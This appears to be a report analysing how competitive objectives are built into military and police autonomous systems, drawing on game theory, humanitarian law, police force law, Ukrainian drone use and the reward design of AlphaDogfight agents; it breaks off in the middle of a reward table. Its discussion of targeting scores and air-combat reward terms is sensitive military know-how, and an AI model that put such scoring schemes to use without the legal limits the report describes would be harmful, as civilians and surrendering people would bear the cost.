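# Competitive objectives in military and police autonomous systems

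## What is an adversarial task, and which machines are given one?

Armed forces and police use a growing range of autonomous systems, machines that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Many of them do work that nobody opposes, such as mapping a building or inspecting a bridge. Others have an adversarial task, one whose success depends on overcoming someone or something that tries to prevent it, such as shooting down an aircraft, hitting a vehicle or keeping up with someone who is running away. Engineers often translate such a task into a competitive objective, a goal that measures success by winning or by the opponent's loss relative to one's own. Soldiers and police officers have duties besides winning, and much of the debate about these machines concerns what happens to those duties when the objective omits them.

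This report uses "autonomous weapon" for a narrower category: weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments and lawyers dispute the term, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a field with no agreed meaning for it. The definition used here depends on who or what selects the target, so a drone that flies itself for a whole attack is not an autonomous weapon if a person picked its target.

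A task is adversarial when the machine faces people who study it and change their methods to defeat it. Searching a collapsed building is dangerous for a rescue robot but not adversarial, because the rubble does not adapt to the robot. An engineer can measure the hazard, add a safety margin and expect that margin to hold next year. An interceptor, a drone or missile that destroys incoming aircraft, has an adversarial task. Russia's Shaheds, long-range attack drones that explode on impact, at first flew mostly below one kilometre, where Ukrainian mobile gun teams shot them down. When they began to cross the front line at two or three kilometres, Ukraine turned to interceptor drones that could climb after them. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russia has since fielded jet-powered versions that reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour and has fitted jammers to attack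 drones to defeat the cheaper interceptors. Because the opponent keeps adapting, an interceptor's success rate in one month may be a poor guide to its success in the next.

The same machine can have an adversarial or a non-adversarial task. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports more than four times as many missions in October 2026 as the 7,511 in January, including logistics and casualty evacuation. A tracked robot that carries a wounded soldier across broken ground has a dangerous task. The task becomes adversarial if an enemy pilot is hunting the robot, even though nobody built it to defeat anyone.

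### Reward, policy and learning

Some of these machines learn by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what follows. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward. Later rewards often count for a little less, so the total has the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. If an interceptor earns 1 for a hit, 0 for a miss and loses 0.01 for each second in flight, training will favour quick hits. Two policies that hit equally often and equally fast earn the same reward, even if one of them tends to bring the wreckage down on a street, because the reward doesn't depend on where the wreckage lands.

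When there is an opponent, the expected total depends on the opponent's policy (σ) as well as the machine's own (π), so it is written V(π, σ). Training against one σ raises V for that opponent and for others who behave much like it, but gives no guarantee for an opponent who behaves differently. In an adversarial task, the opponent has good reason to behave differently.

Many machines with adversarial tasks use no reward. A drone can guide itself with an image recogniser, which engineers train on labelled pictures, and a conventional steering rule that keeps the target in the centre of the frame. The adversarial objective then comes from the people who test and buy the drone, since they decide which results count as good.

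### Three kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, sorts situations by how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. For example, an attacker can send a drone by a northern or a southern route, and a defender can guard only one. If the defender guesses right, the defender scores 1 and the attacker scores −1. If the defender guesses wrong, the scores are reversed. When the defender guards the north with probability p, the attacker's average score is 1 − 2p for going north and 2p − 1 for going south. At p = ½ both averages are zero, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing well. At any other value, one route gives the attacker a positive average. At p = 0.7, the attacker does best by going south every time, for an average score of 0.4. An opponent can therefore exploit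 a predictable defender, whereas a machine working in a collapsed building faces no opponent who could exploit its predictability.

In a common-interest game, the players win or lose together. For example, two search drones from the same team must cover the two halves of a valley, and each scores 1 if they split up and 0 if they both fly to the same half. They can still fail if they have no shared convention about who goes where. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this failure "miscoordination" and use "conflict" only when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They also point out that making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

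Most confrontations between states, and between police and suspects, are mixed-motive games, in which the opponents' interests conflict in part and coincide in part. Imagine two rival patrol boats on converging courses. Each can hold its course or give way:

| | Boat B gives way | Boat B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat A gives way** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: +1 |
| **Boat A holds** | A: +1, B: −1 | A: −10, B: −10 |

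Each crew wants the other to turn, but neither wants a collision. If the other boat is certain to hold its course, giving way is better, because it scores −1 and a collision scores −10.

Now suppose a designer scores boat A's controller competitively, as A's result minus B's. A collision then scores −10 − (−10) = 0. If B gives way, A scores 2 by holding and 0 by giving way. If B holds, A scores 0 by holding and −2 by giving way. Holding is now better whatever B does. Only the scoring has changed, but the subtraction has turned a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one, and the damage that both sides wanted to avoid has cancelled out of the score. Real controllers need not use such a crude measure, but the example shows that a competitive objective can be a substantive choice about what matters, even where it looks like a neutral description of the contest.

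### Task, objective and purpose

People discussing these machines often confuse the task, the objective and the purpose. The task is the immediate job, such as stopping a particular drone. The objective is the quantity that the machine's training or control software maximizes or minimizes, such as the distance by which an interceptor misses. The purpose is what the people who deploy the machine want to achieve, which is usually broader and harder to specify.

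The task, the score and the purpose are easy to distinguish in the case of an interceptor that Ukraine tested in combat in the Kharkiv region in June 2026. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* describes how an operator watches enemy drones in real time, selects one and orders the strike. The system then guides the interceptor, recognises the target and locks on without further help. Its task is to destroy the selected drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister at the time, said the purpose was "more effective protection of Ukrainian cities". An interception directly above a block of flats could complete the task and earn a full score on miss distance while serving that purpose poorly.

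The objective may also be in a test rather than in the software. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how the ministry and Brave1, a government defence technology programme, compared guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass. Six companies passed and won a recommendation for procurement. The announced criteria reward hits and include no vehicle that a drone should leave alone. This is a reasonable way to test guidance, but a company that had worked on restraint would have gained nothing for it in this test, whatever the buyers wanted from the weapon.

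### Five kinds of system

The machines in this debate differ in whom they face and how much they leave to people. Air-combat agents are programs that fly a fighter against another aircraft. They became widely known through AlphaDogfight, a simulated contest run in 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Other software proposes targets but does not fire at them. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* credits one Ukrainian product with detecting Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Developers seldom publish exactly what their software optimises, so the third column below gives the measure each task implies.

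| System | Opponent | What is optimised | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence interceptor | An incoming drone or missile, and the people who design and route it | Miss distance; share of targets destroyed | In the Kharkiv system, which target to attack and whether to strike |
| Attack drone that guides itself | Soldiers or vehicle crews who move, hide and jam signals | Recognition of the target in the camera picture, then a hit | Under Ukraine's official rules, whether to strike; the drone flies the last stretch |
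| Air-combat agent | Another aircraft, with a pilot or a program at the controls | Reward for reaching a firing position and denying one to the opponent | When to begin and end the engagement; in test flights, a safety pilot can take over |
| Software that proposes targets | Forces that use camouflage and decoys | Speed and accuracy of detection | Whether the proposal is right, and whether to attack |
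| Police drone | A person who flees or hides, and who may have done nothing wrong | Keeping the person in view | Whether to send it, whether to go on, and any arrest or use of force |

The last column describes what people are supposed to decide. An operator with one click and a few seconds formally makes a decision, but may have little real choice in practice. The police row differs from the others because an officer's opponent is a member of the public, whom the officer also has a duty to protect.

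### How far use has gone by late 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and the headline numbers are for drones in general. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then out of office, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that a pilot steers by video all the way to the target. UNN's *Next generation interceptors* reports that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026. The ministry announced its combat test of the autonomous model only in June, so human pilots presumably flew most of those interceptions.

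Weapons that guide themselves over the last stretch of an attack are spreading quickly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no absolute number, so the total may still be small. It also says that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes, and that a human still decides whether to attack. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* describes most military drones as under human control, even those with AI help in navigation or targeting. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that flying without a live link to an operator has become fairly common in Ukraine, though a drone without a link can still be heading for a target that a person chose before launch. The evidence for machines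 that choose people to kill is much weaker and rests largely on one reported attack.

### The attack near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, that a test two years earlier had sent out fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records the date and the gist. Kokhanovskyy was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

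Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human pilots later flew drones over the area, and the tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

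If the account is right, these were autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense. Every such weapon needs a target profile, which describes the objects or people its sensors must detect before it attacks. Here the profile seems to have been close to "anything", so people chose only where and when to launch.

Almost all of this rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal traces the claim to him and adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. SOFX reports that the defence ministry did not comment. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) uses the German verb form for hearsay in its headline and presents the attack as a manufacturer's assertion. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) instead states as fact that at least two combatants died, linking to New Scientist and a report in Ars Technica but adding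 no new witnesses.

Kokhanovskyy may have reasons to exaggerate. He makes drones, and a reputation for lethal autonomy may help to sell them. He would also like Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and Small Wars Journal (2026), in an earlier item from June, mentions that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step. However, he publicly described something that his country's current rules forbid, which would be an odd thing to invent at an embassy event. The launch is plausible and the deaths are likely enough. The harder problem is that there was no video link, so nobody watched the drones pick their targets. The later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but it could not easily show which weapon had caused them, on a front where many weapons were in use, or what the software had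 matched before each drone dived.

A Russian strike two years later left better physical evidence, but the case is less clear-cut. On 6 July 2026 a drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites reporting by The New York Times. The attribution comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) identifies the drone's computer as an Nvidia model that is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers. The headline's "fully autonomous" is debatable. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the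 station. It flew with no link to the operators, failed to clear a building and blew up near people sheltering there. The operators had chosen a place and a type of object, and the drone had to find the object and steer to it. Whether the drone selected its target depends on how specific a person's choice must be to count as the selection.

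## Is winning what war and police work require?

A government at war wants to defeat its enemy, but it usually has other aims too, such as keeping its own people alive and reaching a lasting peace. The enemy shares some of these aims. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory on that overlap. He argues that even wars are seldom zero-sum, the exception being a war fought to exterminate the enemy.

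Winning, in Schelling's sense, means "gaining relative to one's own value system", and a side can gain by bargaining or by avoiding damage to both sides. He compares war to a labour dispute. A successful strike does not ruin the employer, and it may never take place if the threat is enough. Similarly, a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it implies a promise to spare an enemy who complies.

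The committee that awarded Schelling a share of the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credited him with turning attention away from zero-sum games such as chess. The idea can be hard to absorb. In a later preface to his book, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who had known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed, until he read the book, that those interests were separable from the conflict. A designer who builds a machine only to pursue the conflict, and leaves the common interest to other people, makes the same assumption.

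### The cost of fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quantifies two states' common interest in avoiding war. Suppose they dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be state A's chance of victory, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the stake. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The width of that range is c₁ + c₂, the total cost of the war. The result assumes that the stake is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

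Fearon does not discuss competitive scores, but his numbers can be used to work out their effect. If each side's score is its own money minus the other's, the two war costs cancel and war scores zero on average. A split of $49 to $51 scores −2 for the side with less, so that side would rather fight than accept it. The range of acceptable deals shrinks from almost $40 to just the even split, which scores no better for either side than fighting.

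Fearon offers reasons why sensible leaders might still go to war. One is that they have private information and a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japanese leaders knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply claimed to be strong, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

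Bargaining can also fail because neither side can bind itself to keep a bargain. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more next year, so its rival may prefer to fight now. An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute wins 70% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $50 after costs, so only an even split can prevent one. If the chance of winning is higher than 70%, no split can. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of splits both sides would accept and make other obstacles to a bargain worse. He also allows that some stakes might be impossible to divide, but finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) replies that even then, there are settlements both sides would prefer to war.

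These obstacles explain why two sides can fail to act on their common interest, but they don't remove it. Fearon sets aside another explanation, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A controller whose score omits those losses resembles such a leader in one respect, because nothing in its objective counts against fighting.

### Hold or strike

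Subtracting the opponent's result changed the best move for the two patrol boats, and it can also change the best move when the choice is whether to attack first. In a hypothetical example, two forces face each other across a border, and each can hold or strike. If only one side strikes, it still suffers some harm, for instance from later reprisals, but much less than the side that held.

| | Side B holds | Side B strikes |
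|---|---|---|
| **Side A holds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: −1 |
| **Side A strikes** | A: −1, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Suppose first that A cares only about its own payoff and believes that B will strike with probability q. Holding gives A an average payoff of −6q, and striking gives −1(1 − q) − 4q = −1 − 3q, so holding is better when q is below one third. A therefore has good reason to reassure B, because B is less likely to strike if it feels safe.

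If A's score is instead its own payoff minus B's, A does better by striking whatever B does. Striking scores 5 rather than 0 if B holds, and 0 rather than −5 if B strikes, so A's estimate of B's intentions no longer matters. Two machines that maximise this score both strike, and each side gets a payoff of −4 when both could have had 0. The result is the same if only A uses such a machine, provided B's commanders care only about their own losses and know how A's machine is scored. They expect A to strike, so they strike too, because their payoff is then −4 rather than −6.

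Subtracting only part of the opponent's payoff can have the same effect. Let the score be A's payoff minus w times B's payoff. If B holds, striking scores −1 + 6w, which is above zero when w exceeds one sixth. If B strikes, striking back is better than holding at any positive w. A machine will therefore always strike if it gives the enemy's loss more than a sixth of the weight it gives its own side's. At a weight of one tenth, it will hold only if the chance of an enemy strike is below about 15%.

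Schelling analysed a closely related game, which he introduced with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. To find out whether such fears feed on each other, Schelling gave each side a small, known chance of attacking irrationally. In his model, either neither side deliberately attacked or both did, and the fears did not build up gradually.

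Fearon doubts that games of this type explain real wars, since two governments that both prefer peace could talk. That is a fair point about governments, but it applies less well to two controllers that each score the difference between their own side's result and the other's. No outcome is better for both of them, so they would have nothing to agree on.

Snidal (1991) raises a more serious reservation in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, a study of contests in which "winning is more important than doing well". Snidal found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two parties. The effect is much weaker when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and weaker still when there are more than two competitors. Hold-or-strike is not a prisoner's dilemma when each side counts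 only its own losses, and peace survives when the weight on the opponent's loss is below one sixth. Whether peace survives therefore depends on how heavily a real objective weighs the opponent's loss, which invented payoffs cannot establish. Researchers have begun to run experiments on escalation between opposing machines.

### What the law adds to the goal

A machine that correctly counted its own side's losses in its score would still leave out people whom the law protects. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out most of the relevant duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The United States has not ratified this treaty, but the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants also binds states as customary law.

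Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A competitive objective can reward violations of this principle if its designers measure the opponent's loss by total damage to the opposing country, because the deaths of that country's civilians then raise the score.

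Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. The Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so applying it requires judging the advantage as well as the harm. A bridge may matter a great deal on the day before an offensive and very little a week later, and a sensor that recognises bridges cannot detect the difference. The rule of distinction does not allow such weighing, because no military advantage makes it lawful to target civilians deliberately. A designer who only subtracts points for each civilian death has therefore not reproduced that rule.

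The duty to take precautions concerns how a force prepares and carries out an attack. Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's journal, takes Article 57 of the treaty as the primary source. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians and obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they discover that the target is not military. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes constant care as a duty about conduct that demands more as the risk to civilians rises. Because the duty concerns conduct, an attack can breach it even if nobody is hurt.

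The law also protects enemies who are out of the fight. Nobody may attack a person who has been captured, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. ICRC guidance calls this a fundamental rule and adds that such people must receive humane treatment. The protection covers anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so it can still apply when a sensor cannot detect a raised hand. Forces that take prisoners when conditions make evacuation impossible must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety, even though each release would count as a loss under a score based on how many soldiers the enemy has left.

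Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* argues that people who have surrendered are protected because there is no military necessity to target them. Schelling's reasoning about threats supplies a further argument. A force that reliably accepts surrender gives its enemies a reason to stop fighting, which they lack if they expect to die whatever they do.

An attacker who shows restraint may miss an opportunity or lose lives when an enemy places weapons among civilians or pretends to surrender. The Protocol forbids both tactics, but it also provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. States that accepted these terms therefore agreed to sometimes forgo a military advantage.

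### What police owe a suspect

Police face stricter limits on lethal force than soldiers do. In war, a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat. The 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials allow police to fire at a person only in grave cases, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Officers may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must normally identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing, so they lose any advantage of surprise.

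Amnesty International's (2017) guidelines on applying the Basic Principles link necessity to minimum force and proportionality to a ban on excessive harm. Force can meet one test and fail the other. If shooting is the only way to stop a fleeing shoplifter, no lesser force would work, but the harm is still far out of proportion to the theft, so the officer must let the shoplifter go. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, though Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding law.

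National law can reach a similar position. In 1974 a police officer in Memphis shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The US Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not use deadly force to prevent an escape unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to others. The Court reasoned partly from the purpose of an arrest. A suspect and society both have an interest in a court deciding whether the suspect is guilty, and a fatal shot prevents that, even though it would be a success under a measure that counts escapes as losses.

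### Can the commander supply the rest?

A designer may reply that a dogfight or a missile interception really is a zero-sum game, and that the wider aims belong to the commander who decides whether to fight. Fearon and Schelling both partly support this reply. Fearon attributes states' secrecy about their war plans to the "strongly zero-sum aspect of military engagements". Schelling distinguishes the skill of carrying out a military mission from the skill of using military power to pursue a nation's objectives. He also notes that game theorists call the zero-sum counterpart of his surprise-attack problem a duelling game, in which the players have already decided to shoot and only have to choose when.

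A contest is not zero-sum if there are two outcomes that both sides would rank in the same order. A missile's last seconds of flight are close to zero-sum, because the attacker wants it to hit, the defender wants to stop it, and there is no time to bargain. But if a missile aimed at an airfield is intercepted, both governments may prefer that the wreckage fall on farmland rather than a housing estate. A dogfight is more clearly not zero-sum, since both sides would rather have both pilots fly home than have both die in a collision. A pilot ordered to protect airspace may also succeed by driving the intruder away.

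The law also applies within the contest itself. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an aircraft over one's own city counts as an attack. Its rules for protecting civilians cover air warfare that may harm people on the ground. Defenders who recognise an enemy medical aircraft off its agreed route must make all reasonable efforts to order it to land and give it time to comply before they attack. A pilot who parachutes from a stricken aircraft may not be attacked during the descent, and after landing in enemy territory must have a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless he is clearly engaging in a hostile act.

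The division of labour can still work, because a narrow score is safe when the machine's choice of action makes no difference to anything outside the contest. Suppose an interceptor can meet a drone over fields, with a 90% chance of a hit, or over blocks of flats, with a 95% chance. A hit is worth 10 to the defender, but wreckage on the flats subtracts 2. Interception is then worth an average of 0.90 × 10 = 9 over the fields and 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 7.6 over the flats. An interceptor that maximises hits would choose the flats. If the commander has already confined interceptions to the fields, the machine can safely maximise hits.

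However, the right instruction depends on what the drone carries. If its warhead could kill so many people that a hit is worth more than 38 on the same scale, the flats become the better choice. The commander may have information about the warhead that the interceptor lacks. A rule fixed in advance will suit some attacks and not others, which is an argument for leaving the choice to a person who has the information and the time to use it. A competitive objective works well over open sea against a missile that the crew has already identified, because few of these problems arise there.

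The arrangement fails when the facts change after the commander has decided. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering when the drone arrives. The duty of precaution still applies during this interval. A speaker at an International Institute of Humanitarian Law roundtable (IIHL, 2021) describes the duty as continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes through it. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a particular level of command upwards, which would support the designer's reply. The speaker rejects that reading and places the duty on those who have both the authority and the practical ability to act. CCDCOE likewise extends the duty to those who carry out attacks.

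A commander who launches a drone without a radio link cannot intervene for the rest of the flight. All precautions must be taken before launch, and whether they can be adequate depends on how predictable the target area is. A radar station on an uninhabited island will probably look much the same after twenty minutes, but the scene at a city petrol station, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, may change in that time.

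Armies give people narrow orders, and these work partly because people understand more than the order states. An infantryman told to take a house does not usually need a separate instruction to spare a child inside. But Schelling warned that even a person with delegated authority in a crisis "cannot necessarily reproduce the decision" that a president or cabinet would have reached together. A machine guided only by a score is much less suited to delegated authority. The risk is greatest where the local action is itself a political decision. When two forces that are not yet at war meet at a border, whoever strikes decides whether to fight, even if the order concerned only a single aircraft.

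The designer's reply also assumes that the commander's judgement is independent of the machine's. Hammond and colleagues mention AI agents that already recommend actions to commanders in battle. If such an agent ranks options by expected enemy losses, the commander who is supposed to supply the wider aims starts with a ranking that does not account for them. To correct for this, the commander needs time and independent information, both of which are scarce during an attack.

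## How does a contest become the objective a machine pursues?

An engineer who trains a machine for a contest needs a number for it to maximise, and the result of the contest is an obvious choice. But the result also depends on the opponent, so the engineer must decide which opponents to prepare for. Game theory's standard answer is the minimax objective, which is to do as well as possible against the most damaging opponent.

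Every policy π has a worst case, the lowest expected total reward V(π, σ) that any opponent's policy σ can hold it to. The minimax objective selects the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over σ of V(π, σ) ]

The name "minimax" describes the opponent's aim, which is to minimise the machine's maximum payoff. The machine faces the same problem from the other side and tries to maximise its minimum payoff. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both calculations give the same number in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, as long as both players can choose at random.

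A defender who relies on this guarantee gives up the chance to exploit a predictable attacker. In the example of the two drone routes, the minimax defender guards each route at random half the time and averages zero. If the attacker sends 80% of its drones by the southern route, a defender who always guards the south averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the minimax defender still averages zero. However, always guarding the south averages −1 once the attacker notices and sends every drone north.

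Minimax also assumes that the opponent's only aim is to lower the machine's score. That is accurate in a zero-sum game but can be badly wrong in a mixed-motive one. In the hold-or-strike example, side A's worst result is −6 if it holds and −4 if it strikes. A minimax planner therefore strikes, even if it counts only its own side's losses, because it ignores the possibility that B would also prefer to hold. Minimax can also favour restraint. It would make a patrol boat give way, since the boat's worst result is −1 if it gives way and −10 if it holds course.

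### A chase with an exact answer

A mathematician can work out the minimax policy for some contests by hand. Rufus Isaacs did this at RAND, a US research institute, for pursuit-evasion games, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) dates research on air-combat algorithms to the 1950s, citing his 1951 report.

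The simplest version is a straight chase. The evader has a lead of 200 metres and runs at 10 metres a second, and the pursuer follows at 15. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so capture takes 200 / 5 = 40 seconds. The score is the time to capture, which the pursuer tries to shorten and the evader tries to lengthen, so the game is zero-sum. On open ground, running directly away is the evader's minimax policy. An evader who runs at a right angle instead is caught in about 18 seconds if the pursuer heads for the point where their paths will cross. The problem becomes harder when the vehicles cannot turn instantly. Isaacs studied a fast car with a wide turning circle that chases a slower pedestrian who can dodge in any direction.

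This calculation has no term for bystanders, surrender or breaking off the chase. The pursuer makes the capture after 600 metres and 40 seconds, whether the route crosses an empty field or a crowded market. If the evader stops after 10 seconds and surrenders, the pursuer covers the remaining 150 metres in another 10, and the surrender counts only as a quicker capture. If the pursuer breaks off because the chase has become too dangerous, it gets the worst possible score because it never makes the capture.

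### Self-play

A dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, has too many possible positions, speeds and turns for an exact solution. Engineers often look for a strong policy through self-play, which means training a system against copies or earlier versions of itself. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, used it to train a program that flies a simulated F-16. Their method has four steps:

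1. **Play.** The policy in training fights an opponent drawn at random from a pool of stored policies. At first the pool contains only one, which flies straight and level.
2. **Score.** The policy earns 100 if it shoots the opponent down. It loses 100 if the opponent shoots it down or if it breaks the altitude limits.
3. **Update.** The learning algorithm makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Play, scoring and updating repeat until the average reward stops rising.
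4. **Add.** The finished policy joins the pool, and a new one starts training against the enlarged pool.

Each generation therefore learns a reply to all its predecessors. If no policy could average more than zero against the pool, choosing from the pool at random would be a minimax policy. Training can show only that one algorithm failed to find a policy that averages more than zero, and a real opponent may try something that no policy in the pool did.

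Chai and colleagues trained three generations of policies and ran 64 fights between each pair. The second generation beat the first in 87.5% of fights. The third beat the second in 84.4% but beat the first in only 78.1%. They explain that a policy trained against the whole pool of opponents may do less well against one particular member. The explanation is reasonable, but the third generation won only six fewer fights against the first than the second did, which could be chance.

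The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials for DARPA, used a similar method to build practice opponents for the competing teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adds a copy of the newest agent to the pool of opponents whenever that agent's share of wins reaches a target. The system estimates each agent's skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess, and picks stronger opponents more often.

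In this arrangement, winning determines both the reward in each fight and which agents survive as opponents for the next generation. A designer could add a penalty for dangerous flying to the reward, but an Elo rating depends only on who won and how strong the opponents were. If developers choose the final agent by its record of wins, they may discard a more careful agent that won slightly less often.

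### How AlphaDogfight kept score

DARPA started AlphaDogfight in 2019 as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme meant to increase pilots' trust in autonomous systems. Eight teams entered, including the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin and Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees. The teams competed against APL's agents and each other in earlier rounds, then met in a three-day final in August 2020.

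Each fight put two simulated F-16s against each other for up to 300 seconds, with guns as the only weapon. As Pope and colleagues describe the rules, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The simulator did not model individual shots, so pointing accurately was enough. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

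(3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 0.96 at 600 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. Outside the range of 500 to 3,000 feet it was zero. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, which also happened if it went below 1,000 feet. If time ran out first, the fight was a draw.

The formula strongly rewards staying on course in a head-on pass. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a constant closing speed of v feet per second. If one keeps the other in its cone from 3,000 feet to 500, it does 1,250/v of damage. If it turns away at 1,000 feet, it does only 800/v, so the last fifth of the approach supplies 36% of the damage. The aircraft gains nothing more below 500 feet, but at that distance and a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the two are half a second from collision.

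The formula also leaves out the direction the target faces, so a second of fire from behind does as much damage as one from the front at the same distance. Pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent because the opponent then cannot shoot back. An agent that aims more accurately than its opponent needs that protection less.

### Lockheed Martin's reward terms

An untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of a manoeuvring aircraft, so it would rarely have received any reward from the contest's score. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps towards the goal. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping "is prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They preferred to train their own agents on progressively harder tasks.

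Pope and colleagues trained three separate policies and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. The "control zone" policy tried to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not dislodge it. The other two policies were "shooters". The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at close range, while the conservative one earned the same at any distance within its firing range. The policies had different reward terms:

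| Reward term | Control zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Position behind the opponent, with the nose pointing at it | Reward, with a penalty when the positions are reversed | None |
| Nose pointing away from the opponent | Covered by the position term | Penalty |
| Closing in from behind | Reward, with a penalty when the opponent does so | None |
| Opponent inside the agent's gun cone | Reward | Reward |
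| Agent inside the opponent's gun cone | Penalty | Penalty |
| Flying too low | Penalty | Penalty |
| Getting too close while behind the opponent | Penalty | None |

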